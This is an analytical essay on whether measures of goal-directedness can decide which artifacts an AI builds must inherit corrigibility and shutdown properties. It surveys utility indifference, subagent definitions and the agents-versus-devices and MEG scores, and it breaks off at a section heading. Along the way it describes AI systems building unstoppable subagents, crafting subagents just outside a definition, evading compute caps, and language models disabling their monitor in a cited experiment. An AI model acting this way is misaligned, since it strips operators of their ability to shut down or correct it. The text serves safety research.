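# Goal-directedness measures as a test for which AI-built artifacts must inherit safety properties

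## The rule that AI-built agents must be safe, and why it needs a test of agency

A corrigible AI system lets the people in charge of it correct it or shut it down, without resisting or manipulating them. AI systems also write scripts, train models and start other AI systems. Some safety proposals therefore add an inheritance rule, under which any agent that an AI system builds must have the safety properties required of the system itself, such as corrigibility. Because the rule covers only agents, an overseer enforcing it has to decide which artifacts (the things an AI system builds and leaves running or hands over) are agents and which are ordinary tools. A measure of goal-directedness, the degree to which a system's behaviour serves to bring about some outcome, could be used to make this distinction.

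Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues (2015), in *Corrigibility*, give a case that shows what the rule is for. An AI system begins a construction project and writes the software that will control the heavy machinery. Suppose the system stops whenever its operators press a shutdown button, but the software it wrote does not respond to the button. When the operators press it, the system meets every requirement for its own shutdown, but the machines keep digging and lifting, and the operators cannot stop them.

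### Corrigibility and the condition on new agents

Soares and colleagues introduced the term "corrigible" and set four minimum requirements for it. A corrigible system tolerates, and preferably assists, its programmers' attempts to alter it or turn it off. It does not manipulate or deceive them. It tends to repair safety measures such as shutdown buttons when they break, or at least tells the programmers about the breakage. It also preserves the programmers' ability to correct it or shut it down, even as it creates new subsystems or modifies itself. They explain that, under this last requirement, corrigible reasoning lets an agent create new agents only if those agents are corrigible too. The requirement therefore applies to every agent in a chain of builders, however long the chain is.

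The gloss doesn't define "agent". In the formal part of the paper, an agent is a system that maximises the expected value of a utility function. A utility function gives each outcome a number, higher for outcomes the system is supposed to favour, and the agent picks the action with the highest probability-weighted average of these numbers. Few programs on a real computer fit that description literally.

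The condition is narrower in the formal part, where the utility function must give the agent an incentive to construct subagents and successors only insofar as they obey shutdown commands. This version leaves out honesty and repair. The designers choose the builder's utility function so that the builder has no reason to make things that disobey shutdown commands, and nobody inspects the artifact itself. If the designers could do this reliably, they might not need a test of agency.

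Some work on shutdown does not address the inheritance condition. Thorstad (2026), in *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, lists all four requirements but discusses only the first and issues close to it. Thorstad mainly argues that the case for expecting AI systems to resist shutdown, in situations where it would matter most, needs substantial further assumptions and evidence. This criticism largely doesn't apply to the construction example, because nothing in it resists shutdown. The example requires only a builder that has no reason to spend effort on a stop function, or one that forgets to include it.

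### Why an indifferent builder leaves out the stop function

The best-known attempt to shape a builder's incentives is utility indifference. In *Utility indifference*, Armstrong (2010) describes a person with a finger on a detonator, ready to destroy an AI at the first hint of defection. This gives the AI a reason to take control of the detonator or the person. Armstrong proposes removing this reason by making the AI indifferent to the detonation.

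Soares and colleagues, Armstrong among them, work the idea out in a model with three steps. The agent takes an action *a*, observes whether the programmers have pressed the button, and takes a final action. Call N the utility function for normal work and S the one that rewards a proper shutdown. The agent's overall utility is N if nobody presses the button and S + f(*a*) if somebody does, where the correction f is

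f(*a*) = E[N | no press, *a*] − E[S | press, *a*].

E is the expected value given the action and whether the button is pressed. Adding f to S replaces the expected value of S with that of N. The agent expects the same utility whether or not the button is pressed, so it will not give up anything to prevent the press.

The cancellation also removes any reason to build things that stop. Suppose a stop function for the machinery costs the project one unit of N, and that machinery which ignores the button is a disaster by the lights of S. With numbers made up for illustration:

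| | Software that stops | Software that ignores the button |
|---|---|---|
| Expected N if no press | 99 | 100 |
| Expected S if press | 0 | −1,000 |
| Correction f | 99 | 1,100 |
| Total if press (S + f) | 99 | 100 |

The agent prefers the software that ignores the button, because the correction fully offsets the disaster. Soares and colleagues prove that this holds however small the gain in N and however large the loss in S. Before the button press, such an agent acts exactly like an N-maximiser that is certain the button will never be pressed. Soares and colleagues add that Armstrong's version of indifference avoids this failure but still leads agents to act as if they had incorrect beliefs, for example by taking bad gambles.

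In this derivation, the machinery software is a consequence of the action *a*, and S scores that consequence, so no one has to classify the software itself. But Soares and colleagues simply assume that S gives a low score to actions that create subagents that don't respond to shutdown commands. Anyone who tried to write S down would have to specify which things on the building site should stop and what stopping means for each. Soares and colleagues concede that this is hard. Machinery that stops immediately may endanger people nearby, and an agent that must first dismantle what it has started to build would have to keep parts of itself running for hours or days.

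*Corrigibility with Utility Preservation* (2019) takes the incentive approach further, in a simulated car factory. The agent earns reward for building petrol cars until a button is pressed. After that, petrol cars reduce its reward and it should build electric ones. The agent can also build a second petrol line controlled by a subagent, choosing between two designs that cost the same. One stops production when the main agent signals it to, and the other cannot process the signal and keeps building petrol cars. An agent with a standard indifference correction has no preference between them. The paper then adds a term that subtracts 10,000 points whenever the value still achievable after a shutdown falls below a threshold. With this term, the agent builds the line that can be stopped.

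So far the model has not needed a definition of "subagent", because it treats subagents as physical processes that the main agent can start, like any other effect of its actions. A problem arises with a second line that makes only petrol engines. The reward after shutdown counts finished cars, not engines, so the agent has no incentive to give the engine line a stop function. A penalty for every unstoppable subagent would fix this, but its designers would need to define "subagent" and "stopped" with as few loopholes as possible. One awkward case in the paper is a hobby club, which the agent founded and subsidises, where people build petrol engines for fun. The agent can stop the subsidy, but it is much less clear whether it should disband the club.

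*Corrigibility with Utility Preservation* relies on the expectation that a capable agent will want subagents it can stop and redirect, even if they take some extra resources, because it will be unsure which subgoals it will pursue later. This is plausible, but control by the builder is weaker than control by the operators. If only the builder can send a stop signal, the signal protects people only as long as the builder is running and passes their command on.

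### Penalties for bad offspring, and values that copy themselves

*Corrigibility Transformation* (Hudson, 2026) shows how to turn almost any goal into a corrigible one. The agent is first given a way to refuse updates to its goal, including shutdown, without losing any value under that goal. It then has no reason to block updates in ways that would lose value. The new goal rewards each action with the value it would have had if the agent had refused, plus a small bonus for accepting. The agent therefore takes the same actions as before but accepts the updates. Hudson also tested the idea by prompting three language models with coding tasks that they could pass only by cheating. Models that could disable the monitor watching them did so 73% of the time under the ordinary goal and 1% of the time under the transformed one. That result concerns a system's response to its own shutdown, while the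 extension to new agents rests on a proof.

For the extension, Hudson defines a goal as recursively corrigible if it is corrigible and any agents it gives an incentive to create also have recursively corrigible goals. The agent has the free option to refuse updates for itself and all its descendants. Its reward also includes a penalty for each action in a set of actions that create agents without recursively corrigible goals. The penalty is larger than the difference between the highest and lowest values the original goal assigns to any action, so no gain on the task can make up for it.

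The proof takes that set of actions as known. Hudson leaves a full definition of which actions create new agents out of scope, and suggests that in the short term designers could approximate the set by actions that train a neural network on an incorrigible goal. The proof's constraint on the builder's incentives therefore depends on a classification of artifacts that somebody has to supply. The approximation would also miss a common way of making an agent, in which a system writes a prompt and a loop around a model that someone else trained, without doing any training itself.

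In the 2026 workshop paper *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents*, Nayebi calls the inheritance condition "corrigible progeny". In all future rounds, every subagent must shut down on request, must not interfere with the off switch, and must hold its own subagents to the same conditions. A subagent is any new process that the builder starts from source code, weights or a prompt, using an explicit spawn action. Nayebi secures the condition by having the spawn action pass on the builder's values, which are five separate utility functions weighted so that deference to the human comes first and task performance comes last.

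This definition removes the need to measure agency, but it classifies some programs oddly. A script that copies files every night counts as a subagent if the builder spawns it from source code, even though the script has no place to store five utility functions. A program that the builder writes to disk and a person launches a week later falls outside the definition.

An overseer who skips classification and checks every artifact directly for corrigibility faces a limit proved by Nayebi. No algorithm can decide, for every agent and environment, whether the agent will ever violate corrigibility. Such an algorithm would also solve the halting problem (telling whether an arbitrary program ever finishes), which is impossible. The check becomes tractable over a fixed, finite number of steps, but the overseer then learns nothing about later steps.

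### Attempts to say what a subagent is

Neither *Corrigibility with Utility Preservation* nor Hudson's work defines the things to which the rule applies. Two early blog posts on AI control tried to find a definition. According to *The subagent problem is really hard*, the question matters because turning off the original AI achieves little once it has created subagents to carry out its task. Subagents also get around other restrictions. For example, an AI with a cap on its computer cycles can build a second AI without one.

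The post calls a subagent almost impossible to define and lists many doubtful cases, including a corporation, an employee, and a thousand pieces of code on different computers that occasionally communicate. Its best proposal is that subagents are reactive intelligences with planning abilities. One could recognize them because they compensate for surprises, so a random event that ought to have large effects, such as a meteor on course for Earth, ends up having small ones. But, as the post points out, a builder that knew this definition could program its subagents not to react this way.

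*Tackling the subagent problem* attempts a graded measure of agency. A paperclip lies behind one of a hundred doors, and opening one door permanently seals the others. Before going to sleep, an AI programs a simple robot to fetch the paperclip. Someone will announce the right door a few seconds after the AI falls asleep. A robot that picks a door at random succeeds 1% of the time, and one that processes the announcement succeeds every time. Adding a human guard allows finer distinctions. A robot with a neutron bomb can remove the guard without looking, one with a cannon has to aim, and one with neither has to bargain or deceive. The scale runs from a prepared action, such as a random choice of door, to the AI moving into the robot and controlling it fully.

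This measures goal-directedness roughly, by comparing the artifact with a baseline that ignores information. The grade depends on which doors, guards and weapons someone chose for the trial. The post predicts that the approach will fail without something more, and warns that an imperfect definition of a subagent gives an AI an excuse to build one that falls just outside the definition.

Even a perfect definition of agency would not fully protect the operators' control. Suppose the AI system on the building site either commits the project to a delivery schedule that nobody can alter, or hands deliveries to a program that follows the same schedule and ignores all commands. The lorries arrive at the same times and the operators lose the same control in both cases, but only the program could count as a subagent. An inheritance rule therefore needs a companion rule about irrevocable decisions.

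### Five artifacts

The measures in the following sections all face the same five artifacts. Each could come out of the building-site project.

- A backup script with fixed commands. It copies the site plans to a second server every night, and runs the same commands in the same order whatever is happening on the site.
- A two-line if-then rule such as a thermostat's. It turns a heater on when the temperature of the setting concrete falls below 10 degrees and off when it rises above 15. It does respond to the world, and people easily describe it as trying to keep the concrete warm.
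- A solver or route planner. Given a map and a list of deliveries, it compares a great many routes, returns the shortest it finds and stops. It may search very hard for a good answer, but a person or another program has to act on the answer.
- A frozen policy from reinforcement learning, here one that moves a crane. A policy is the rule, written or learned, that maps what a system observes to what it does. Hudson writes it as a function from each state to a probability distribution over actions. Reinforcement learning adjusts the policy by trial and error to raise a reward, and the policy is frozen when its parameters no longer change after training. A goal shaped this artifact, whether or not the finished program represents that goal anywhere.
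- A fine-tuned language model that runs in a loop with tools. It orders building materials: it reads messages, calls a tool to compare prices or place an order, takes in the result and decides on the next call.

The last kind is now an ordinary product. OpenAI's *Multi agent*, a page of developer documentation, describes software that gives a model tools to create, message, wait for and interrupt subagents. OpenAI's *Subagents*, the corresponding page for the coding system Codex, defines a subagent as a delegated agent that Codex starts to handle a specific task. That definition is good enough for a manual, but an overseer cannot use it to sort agents from other artifacts because it uses the word "agent" without defining it.

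Most people would exempt the backup script from the rule and apply it to the language model with tools. A measure that gets either of these wrong is seriously flawed. The thermostat rule, the planner and the crane policy are harder to classify, and the opening case was written so that its machinery software could be any of the three.

### What a usable test must do

A test of agency can wrongly exempt an agent (a false negative), which then runs without the safety properties the rule was meant to secure, or wrongly impose an agent's duties on a tool (a false positive). Neither error is negligible, and the discussion of thresholds will compare how serious they are. Soares and colleagues point out that even a real agent should not put preserving its shutdown behaviour above everything else, since it might then use up valuable resources repeatedly checking that it could still shut down.

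They also explain why the line between agents and tools matters. It is easy to program a simple system to stop when someone presses a button. The problems of corrigibility arise only when a system has enough autonomy and general intelligence to consider disabling its shutdown code, manipulating its programmers or building new agents without buttons. A stop function is easy enough to add that an overseer could demand one of nearly every artifact, and rules based on capability or origin could go further without measuring agency. But a duty not to manipulate anyone does not apply to a script that copies files.

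An overseer needs the test result before the artifact is released, because shutting down the builder may no longer help once the artifact is running. If the classification is to enter the builder's reward, as in Hudson's penalty, it has to be available even earlier, when the builder is choosing what to make. A measure that needs months of field observation comes too late for either purpose.

The verdict must also rest on evidence that the overseer can get. This will often include source code or weights and records of trial runs in a closed environment, but it may not include the training history. The builder's account of the artifact's purpose is reliable only if the builder is honest. Nayebi's result also suggests that a test that depends on what an arbitrary program will ever do may have no general method of reaching an answer, so the evidence has to come from a bounded inspection.

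Finally, the verdict should not depend on arbitrary modelling choices. In the robot example, two overseers who pick different guards can give the same robot different grades. Someone who lists "warm concrete" among the thermostat rule's possible goals may find that it fits the rule's behaviour perfectly, while someone who models only the position of the switch finds a fixed response to a number. Every measure needs some choices like these, but reasonable choices must lead to the same verdict, or there must be a good reason to prefer one of them.

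## The intentional stance and the probability that a system is an agent

The thermostat rule can be described as a fixed response to a number or as a pursuit of warm concrete. One way to choose between these descriptions is to ask which predicts the rule's behaviour better. This idea comes from the philosophy of mind, and a formula based on it now gives the probability that a system is an agent.

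### Three stances

The philosopher Daniel Dennett introduced the intentional stance in *Intentional Systems* (1971) with the example of a person playing chess against a computer and trying to predict its next move. From the physical stance, the player would trace the effects of the input energy through the machine, which is possible in principle but hopeless in practice. This stance is mostly useful for breakdowns, for example when the computer is unplugged and will not reply. From the design stance, the player ignores the hardware, assumes that the computer works as designed, and works through its program step by step. Even the designers of the best chess computers cannot do this. The player can still take the intentional stance by assuming that the computer has certain goals and information, working out the most rational move, and expecting that move.

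Predictions from both the design stance and the intentional stance fail when a part breaks. Those from the intentional stance also fail when the design is poor, because a weak program will not find the best move. Dennett treated the choice between stances as practical. The same person can take the intentional stance when playing against the computer, the design stance when reprogramming it and the physical stance when repairing it.

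Dennett (1981) argues in *True Believers* that an observer is free to adopt the intentional stance or not, but whether it would succeed is an objective fact. If he is right, the stance is less subjective than it sounds, which matters if a safety rule is to rely on it. Dennett imagines Martians who can predict every particle in a stockbroker's body. He argues that they would still miss something real if they didn't see that many different finger movements and sounds would place the same order for 500 shares, and that the market would react the same way to any of them.

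The intentional stance works at least a little on almost anything. One could say that the lectern in a lecture hall wants to stay at the centre of the civilised world and believes it is already there, which correctly predicts that it will stay put. Dennett rules the lectern out because attributing these beliefs and desires to it adds no predictive power. Everybody already knew it would stay put and chose the beliefs and desires to fit.

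### Why the thermostat is a borderline case

The thermostat is a slightly better candidate for the intentional stance than the lectern, but Dennett calls it a "degenerate" case. One might grant it half a dozen beliefs, such as that the room is too cold or that the boiler is on, but even this is too generous. The same mechanism could regulate the water in a tank or the speed of a train if it were attached to other inputs and outputs, so nothing in it is specifically about heat.

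Dennett then imagines improving the thermostat by giving it an eye that can recognise shivering occupants, some facts about geography, and the ability to buy fuel from the cheapest reliable dealer. With each addition, the device becomes harder to use for anything except heating a room, and its internal states fit fewer interpretations. Eventually it has beliefs about heat and about this room, but there is "no magic moment" at which it acquires them. Because these differences are all of degree, the theory doesn't supply the cut-off needed for a rule that applies to some artifacts and not to others.

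In *Comments on Dennett from a Cautious Ally*, Jonathan Bennett offers a condition that might help, which is that the goal should unite behaviours that the mechanism does not. An animal seeks food in many ways, triggered by different sensory inputs, and a physiological account is unlikely to reveal anything that these behaviours share and others lack. The thermostat rule has one kind of input and one way of warming concrete, so its mechanism already explains everything the goal would. The language model that orders building materials can compare prices, write to a supplier or split an order, so the goal explains much more in its case.

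### Agents and devices as rival descriptions

In *Agents and Devices*, Orseau, McGill and Legg (2018) turn the comparison of stances into a calculation. They call a system a device if a direct mapping from inputs to outputs describes it best, and an agent if the function it optimises does. They leave out the design stance.

An observer records a system's inputs *x* and outputs *y* over a number of steps. On the device side there is a large set of possible mappings *d*. Each has a prior weight w(*d*) and gives some probability to the recorded outputs. The device score is the weighted average of these probabilities:

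M_device = Σ w(*d*) · P(*y* | *x*, *d*).

On the agent side there is a set of utility functions *u*, one for each possible goal. For each goal, the observer uses a model of the environment to work out the best actions at every step. An agent with that goal takes one of the best actions with probability 1 − ε and makes an error with probability ε. The observer treats all error rates from 0 to 1 as equally likely and averages over them, then averages over the goals:

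M_agent = Σ w(*u*) · P(*y* | *x*, *u*).

Both sides start with a prior probability of one half. By Bayes' rule, the halves cancel and the result is

P(agent) = M_agent / (M_agent + M_device).

Orseau and colleagues tried this in a gridworld, a simple simulated maze where a triangle moves up, down, left or right among walls and four coloured balloons, which are the possible goals. A device reacts only to the kind of cell in front of it and its own last move. This gives 24 contexts and more than 10¹⁴ deterministic devices.

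We can apply their formulas to a case where the triangle makes ten moves, each of which is the only best move towards the red balloon. Averaged over error rates, this path has a probability of 1/11 under the red goal. Since that goal has a prior weight of 1/4, the agent score is at least 1/44. If the ten moves happened in ten different contexts, the device score is (1/4)¹⁰, or about one in a million. If the triangle made the same move ten times in a single context, the device score is 1/286, which is much closer to the agent score. The agent score therefore has the largest advantage when one goal accounts for many different reactions, which is similar to Bennett's condition.

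### Results in the gridworld

The table gives negative log-likelihoods, meaning minus the natural logarithm of the probability that each description assigns to the whole path. A lower number means a better prediction, and a difference of 1 corresponds to a factor of about 2.7 in probability.

| Path of the triangle | Device | Agent | Probability of agency |
|---|---|---|---|
| Running in circles | 18.01 | 37.48 | below 0.000001 |
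| Straight to a balloon | 18.16 | 11.31 | 0.999 |
| Following walls | 20.09 | 45.55 | below 0.000001 |
| Poor route to a balloon | 83.53 | 72.04 | 0.99999 |
| Random moves | 141.64 | 144.11 | 0.08 |

For the straight path, the gap is 18.16 − 11.31 = 6.85. The path is therefore e^6.85, or about 944, times as probable under the agent description as under the device description. With equal priors, the probability of agency is 944/945, or about 0.999.

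The poor route took 66 moves where 36 would have been enough, yet the test still favours an agent, and by a wider margin. This balloon is hard to reach, and the device descriptions predict the long path to it poorly. This is useful for an inheritance rule, because an agent should not be exempt just for being inefficient.

The result for the random path is less reassuring, because assigning each of the four moves a probability of 1/4 would score 138.6 over the 100 steps, which is better than both descriptions. The verdict of "probably a device" therefore means only that the device description fits less badly than the other. An overseer using this test would also want to report the score for uniform guessing.

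The choice of goals also matters. Orseau and colleagues remark that the wall-following triangle may seem to want to avoid walls, but that a simple rule, to turn right when there is a wall in front, removes the appearance of agency. But avoiding walls was not among the four goals, so the score of 45.55 shows only that the triangle wasn't trying to reach a balloon.

In a further trial, the triangle heads for one balloon but turns towards another before reaching the first. An agent model with one fixed goal scores 92.14 on this path and the device model 64.49, so the triangle is classified as a device. Orseau and colleagues then let the goal change with a probability of 1/(*t* + 1) at step *t*. The agent score drops to 30.30, and the same path is now classified as almost certainly an agent's. Rajcic and Søgaard (2025), in *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, argue that measures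 of goal-directedness indicate only how well a formal model fits a system, and this trial is a good example. There is a reason to prefer the second model, though, since people often change their goals partway, as do programs that take new instructions.

### How the prior over programs can decide the verdict

The sets of devices and goals in the gridworld are small, but for real software an observer would need prior weights over all programs that might describe the artifact. Orseau and colleagues discuss two choices of weights, and each creates a problem.

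Solomonoff's prior gives a program of ℓ bits the weight 2^(−ℓ), regardless of its running time. The device programs therefore include an interpreter that takes any goal and computes the best actions for it. With this interpreter, any behaviour that can be described as an agent's can also be described as a device's, but the description is longer by the interpreter's length. If that length is *c* bits, the odds in favour of agency can never rise above 2^*c* to 1, however long the observation lasts.

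The length *c* depends on the programming language. In a language without any planning functions, the interpreter is long and the limit hardly matters. In a language where a short command calls a planner, *c* might be only one bit, and the probability of agency could not exceed 2/3 for any artifact. Two overseers who agree on all the evidence could therefore reach different verdicts if they measure program length in different languages.

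The speed prior also penalises programs that take a long time to run. This penalises the device description for the computation involved in planning, but not the agent description, because the definition of an agent assumes the best actions. Orseau and colleagues warn that everything may then look like an agent. To correct for this, they suggest squaring the prior weight of each goal, from 2^(−ℓ) to 2^(−2ℓ). For a goal that takes ten bits to write down, this adds a penalty of ten bits, or 6.93 on the scale of the gridworld scores, which is slightly more than the agent description's lead on the straight path. They offer the factor of two as an example and don't derive it, so if an overseer adopted it, some verdicts would depend on a number chosen by hand.

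### The five artifacts

The backup script counts as a device under almost any reasonable prior. A goal such as "there is a second copy of the plans" predicts that the script will copy the folders, but not in what order. With five folders, 120 orders serve that goal equally well, and the script always uses the same one. Once the device description includes that order, the log odds shift against the agent description by ln 120, or about 4.8, every night.

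Orseau and colleagues follow Dennett in treating the thermostat rule as a borderline case, because "if it is too cold, start heating" and "keep the temperature close to the target" are about equally simple. If the two descriptions also predict equally well, the probability of agency is 0.5, and a one-bit difference in length moves it to 1/3 or 2/3. More evidence doesn't necessarily settle the matter. The rule on the building site leaves the heater as it is between 10 and 15 degrees, while the goal of keeping the concrete in that range permits either setting. Ten readings in the range would favour the device description by about 1,000 to 1, but adding "and switch as rarely as possible" to the goal can restore the tie.

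The route planner looks like an agent under this test. Ten deliveries can be made in about 3.6 million orders, and the goal "the shortest route" identifies the right one. A device description that predicts no better than chance loses about 15 points on every new map. The planner's own code is a device description that predicts perfectly, but it is much longer than the goal unless the language has a built-in route-finding command. The planner stops after returning its answer, and somebody else has to act on it, but neither fact affects the test result. If the planner should be exempt, that result is a false positive.

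The crane policy resembles an example from Orseau and colleagues, the policy network of DeepMind's go-playing program AlphaGo. This neural network can play at a high level without the search through future moves that the full program adds. A mechanical description of it would be mostly a long list of apparently arbitrary weights, whereas "it wants to win at the game of go" is very short. The crane policy also has many weights and a short goal. So there can be a strong case for taking the intentional stance toward a purely reactive system. This test does not require an agent to search internally, though whether agency requires such search is a separate dispute.

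The example is informal, though, and the formula would be hard to apply to it. The observer would have to know the best move in every position, which nobody can compute for go. The error model is also too crude, because it treats all moves but the best as equally likely errors, while a strong network's mistakes are usually decent moves.

The verdict can also depend on the length of the trial. Suppose the crane policy takes a million bits to write down, and the best agent description wastes half a bit per decision because the crane moves imperfectly. The full list of weights predicts every decision exactly, so it needs no bits beyond the first million. After two million decisions, or about 56 hours at ten decisions per second, the agent description has wasted a million bits, and the verdict changes from agent to device. The figures are invented, but the effect follows from the formula whenever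 the device prior includes the exact program. The result is stranger still because a planner that always finds the true shortest route would never be reclassified in this way.

The intentional stance is most useful in practice when the artifact is a fine-tuned language model with tools. *Trilemma* (2026) studies language-model agents that have to choose between honesty, confidentiality and finishing a task. According to the paper, attributing a goal to an agent based on the first half of a run usually lets us forecast the second half far better than we could without it. This is close to Dennett's criterion, but the paper uses it to defend human-like vocabulary and does not score the descriptions with and without a goal.

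Other evidence is less favourable. *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (2025) explains that we can infer someone's beliefs from their actions if we know their desires, but a language model's beliefs and desires are often both uncertain, which leaves the attribution "very underdetermined". Models that take real actions may be easier to interpret than models that only produce text, because there are more occasions when their actions can contradict their words. The materials-ordering model takes such actions, but if it buys the more expensive of two identical loads of timber, it could have a different goal, have misread a price, or have made a random error. The gridworld test avoids this problem by assuming a known maze and only four goals.

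The test therefore gives the expected answers for the two easy artifacts, the script and the language model, though the evidence for the second answer is informal. For the other three, the answer can change with the wording of the goal, the programming language or the length of the trial.

### Accidental success and single decisions

*Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) raises two objections to this approach. One is that it considers only what a system actually does, so it may count a system as an agent when its behaviour is optimal by accident. For example, a rock that happens to be exactly the right size to block a pipe is ideal for reducing the flow of water, but it would not adapt if the pipe were wider.

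The rock poses little problem for Orseau and colleagues because, as with Dennett's lectern, a description without goals works just as well. "It stays where it is" is at least as short as "it wants to block the pipe" and predicts the same behavior equally well. A recording is a better counterexample. In the gridworld, the experimenter can make the triangle follow any chosen sequence of moves, and the formula uses only the moves. A triangle replaying a list of moves that leads straight to the balloon gets the same 0.999 as one that finds its own way.

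On the building site, the AI system could plan a path for an excavator and save it as a fixed list of movements. In a trial under the planned conditions, the program that plays back the list would look like an agent. If the overseer moved the pile of sand, the excavator would still drive to the old place, and the agent description would start to fail. Varying the conditions removes much of the objection, at least where the overseer can arrange such trials. Kenton and colleagues go further and define an agent as a system that adapts when the consequences of its actions change, which leads to different verdicts on the thermostat and the frozen policy.

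Their other objection is that some systems have too few possible behaviours. Suppose an artifact decides once whether to release a payment to a contractor. An agent description can at best predict this one decision with certainty, while the device description gives it a probability of 1/2. The odds are then 2 to 1 and the probability of agency is 2/3, even if a sophisticated program weighed a lot of evidence before deciding. Repeating the decision helps only if the answer varies with the circumstances, because "always pay" is as short as any goal. This objection seems more concerning than the rock example, since a single approval can matter more than thousands of crane movements.

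### Whether agents and devices can be separated at all

A more general objection comes from a theorem about what McGregor, timorl and Virgo (2025) call teleo-environments in *Formalising the intentional stance 2*. A teleo-environment combines a goal with an environment that the system might be taken to believe in. A policy is optimal for a teleo-environment if no other policy has a higher chance of reaching the goal at least once. McGregor et al. prove that a policy is the only optimal one for some teleo-environment exactly when the policy is deterministic.

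The proof that every deterministic policy qualifies constructs an environment in which any departure from the policy permanently rules out success, so that the policy is the only optimal one. Under this construction, the backup script is an ideally rational agent that believes it must run exactly these commands in this order. A language model that picks its words partly at random would not qualify in the same way, because a random mixture is never the only optimal policy when all policies are available. Unique optimality would therefore misclassify both of the easy cases if it were the criterion for the inheritance rule.

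McGregor and colleagues conclude that their work casts doubt on whether asking if a behaviour is optimal for some task can, even in principle, distinguish agents from non-agents. They note that Orseau and colleagues assume from the start that both classes are well defined. In the less technical companion paper, *Formalising the intentional stance 1* (2025), they call the theorem in a sense a "no-go theorem", but also, more cautiously, a challenge that a behavioural test would have to overcome.

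The formula from Orseau and colleagues provides a partial answer, because it tests whether the goals that fit the behaviour have enough prior weight, not just whether such a goal exists. The goal built for the backup script contains a complete copy of the script, so it is about as long as the device description and has no advantage over it. But this answer works only if the prior penalises long goals, and the result again depends on the programming language in which the observer measures their length. The theorem therefore doesn't rule out comparing descriptions, but the comparison needs a prior that somebody has to justify.

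McGregor and colleagues concede that their framework cannot yet be used to tell which attributions of goals and beliefs are better or more natural than others. They doubt it would ever be useful to explain a real system's behavior by attributing to it the belief that it must act exactly as it does. They suggest that a solution might lie in bounded rationality, under which a system only has to be the best among those with the same limits on memory or other resources.

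Instead of comparing predictions, an overseer with the source code could try to look inside the system. *Interpreting systems as solving POMDPs* (Biehl and Virgo, 2022) proposes checking whether a system's internal states can stand for beliefs that change with new information exactly as Bayes' theorem requires, and whether its actions are the best ones given those beliefs and some goal. However, this definition excludes approximate updating, so it would probably exclude most trained networks, including the two artifacts that matter most for the rule. A system can also have several consistent interpretations, and the beliefs in them may not match its real surroundings.

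These proposals, apart from that of Orseau and colleagues, belong to a research programme on "as-if" agency, which studies what it means to treat a system as if it were an agent, without settling what else a true agent would need. McGregor and colleagues use this to defend the inclusion of thermostats, since researchers have long disagreed about whether simple feedback systems are agents. They argue that even if thermostats lack something important, a theory should still explain in what sense they behave like agents, and a simple case is a good place to work that out. This is a sound reason for a theory of agency to cover the thermostat, but not for giving it an agent's duties. An overseer who used the as-if definition to assign duties would have to include the backup script too.

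## Scoring how well a goal predicts behaviour

When an observer compares agent and device descriptions, the prior weights of programs can decide the verdict. *Measuring Goal-Directedness* (MacDermott, Fox and colleagues, 2024) avoids these weights by comparing a goal with chance instead of with a mechanical description. Its measure, maximum entropy goal-directedness (MEG), is how much better a utility function predicts a system's choices than uniform guessing does. Like the agents-and-devices test, MEG builds on Dennett's intentional stance, but it gives a score with no built-in cut-off.

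### Calculating the score

The standard example is a mouse in the middle of a small grid. Cheese is equally likely to be on the left or the right. The mouse observes which side it is on, moves left or right, and either gets the cheese or doesn't.

The observer first draws up a causal model, which lists the variables, shows which directly influence which, and gives the probability of each variable's values given its direct causes. The variables here are the position of the cheese (S), the mouse's move (D) and whether the mouse gets the cheese (T). The observer chooses D as the decision and T as the target, then proposes a utility function over the target, such as +1 for getting the cheese and −1 for missing it.

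The next step is to work out what behaviour this utility function predicts. If it predicted only the best move, a mouse that sometimes made mistakes could never count as pursuing cheese. MacDermott and colleagues therefore take every expected utility that some policy could attain, here anything from −1 to +1. For each one they find the policy with the highest entropy, which is the most random policy that still attains it. Such a policy assumes nothing about the mouse except how well it does. For a single decision, all of these policies have the form

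π_β(*d* | *s*) = exp(β · E[U | *d*, *s*]) / Σ exp(β · E[U | *d*′, *s*]),

where the sum runs over all available moves *d*′. The number β expresses how strongly the policy favours better moves. At β = 0 it moves at random, at a very large β it almost always makes the best move, and at a negative β it prefers the worse one.

Finally, the observer finds the β that best predicts what the mouse actually does and subtracts the score of uniform guessing:

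MEG_U(π) = max_β E_π[ Σ ( log π_β(D | Pa_D) − log(1/|D|) ) ].

Here π is the mouse's real policy, Pa_D stands for the variables that directly influence the decision, and |D| is the number of options. If there are several decisions, the sum includes all of them. With natural logarithms the unit is the nat, and one bit is 0.69 nats.

If a mouse heads for the cheese 80% of the time, the best prediction gives that move a probability of 0.8, which makes β equal to ln 2. The average log probability of this prediction is 0.8 ln 0.8 + 0.2 ln 0.2 = −0.50. A uniform guess gives ln 0.5 = −0.69, so the score is the difference, 0.19. If the mouse always heads for the cheese, the best prediction is certain and has a log probability of 0, so the score is 0.69.

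For tasks with many decisions, MacDermott and colleagues use an algorithm that works backwards from the last decision to find the policy for a given β. They then compare this policy's expected utility with the real system's, raising β if the policy does worse and lowering it if it does better, until the two match. The observer doesn't need a written causal model, but must be able to run other policies in the same environment, so a log of the artifact's past behaviour isn't enough.

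Often nobody knows which utility function to propose. The observer can then specify just the target and use the highest score that any utility function over it achieves. For the mouse, there are effectively three utility functions to try: one favours cheese, one favours no cheese, and one is indifferent.

### Bounds, scale and influence

The score cannot fall below zero, and a system that acts uniformly at random scores zero. The upper bound is the sum of log |D| over all decisions. A system reaches it if its policy is the only optimal one for the utility function. If several policies are optimal, following one of them is weaker evidence that the system is pursuing that goal. For example, if two of a mouse's four moves are equally good, the best prediction from the utility function gives each a probability of 1/2, so a mouse that always makes the same good move scores ln 4 − ln 2 = 0.69 instead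 of the maximum of 1.39.

Multiplying a utility function by any number except zero, or adding a constant, leaves the score unchanged. This is an improvement on an older method, which puts the utility function into the formula with β fixed at 1. Under that method, doubling the utilities raises the log probability of a mouse that always gets the cheese from −0.13 to −0.018, so the mouse looks more goal-directed only because the utilities are larger.

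Because the multiplier can be negative, a mouse that always runs away from the cheese also scores 0.69. MacDermott and colleagues mention that one could give such a mouse a negative score instead. The unsigned score seems better for an inheritance rule, because an artifact that reliably prevents something may need a stop function as much as one that reliably causes it.

They also prove that a system scores zero for any utility function it cannot affect. In that case every policy attains the same expected utility, so the only available prediction is the most random policy, which is uniform guessing.

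Another theorem applies when a decision affects a distant outcome only through certain nearer variables. The system then scores at least as high for the nearer variables as for the distant outcome. An overseer who suspects that a program is working towards something next year could therefore measure its score for tomorrow's state of the building site, as long as the measured variables include every route by which the program could affect next year's outcome.

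### Two scripts and a planner

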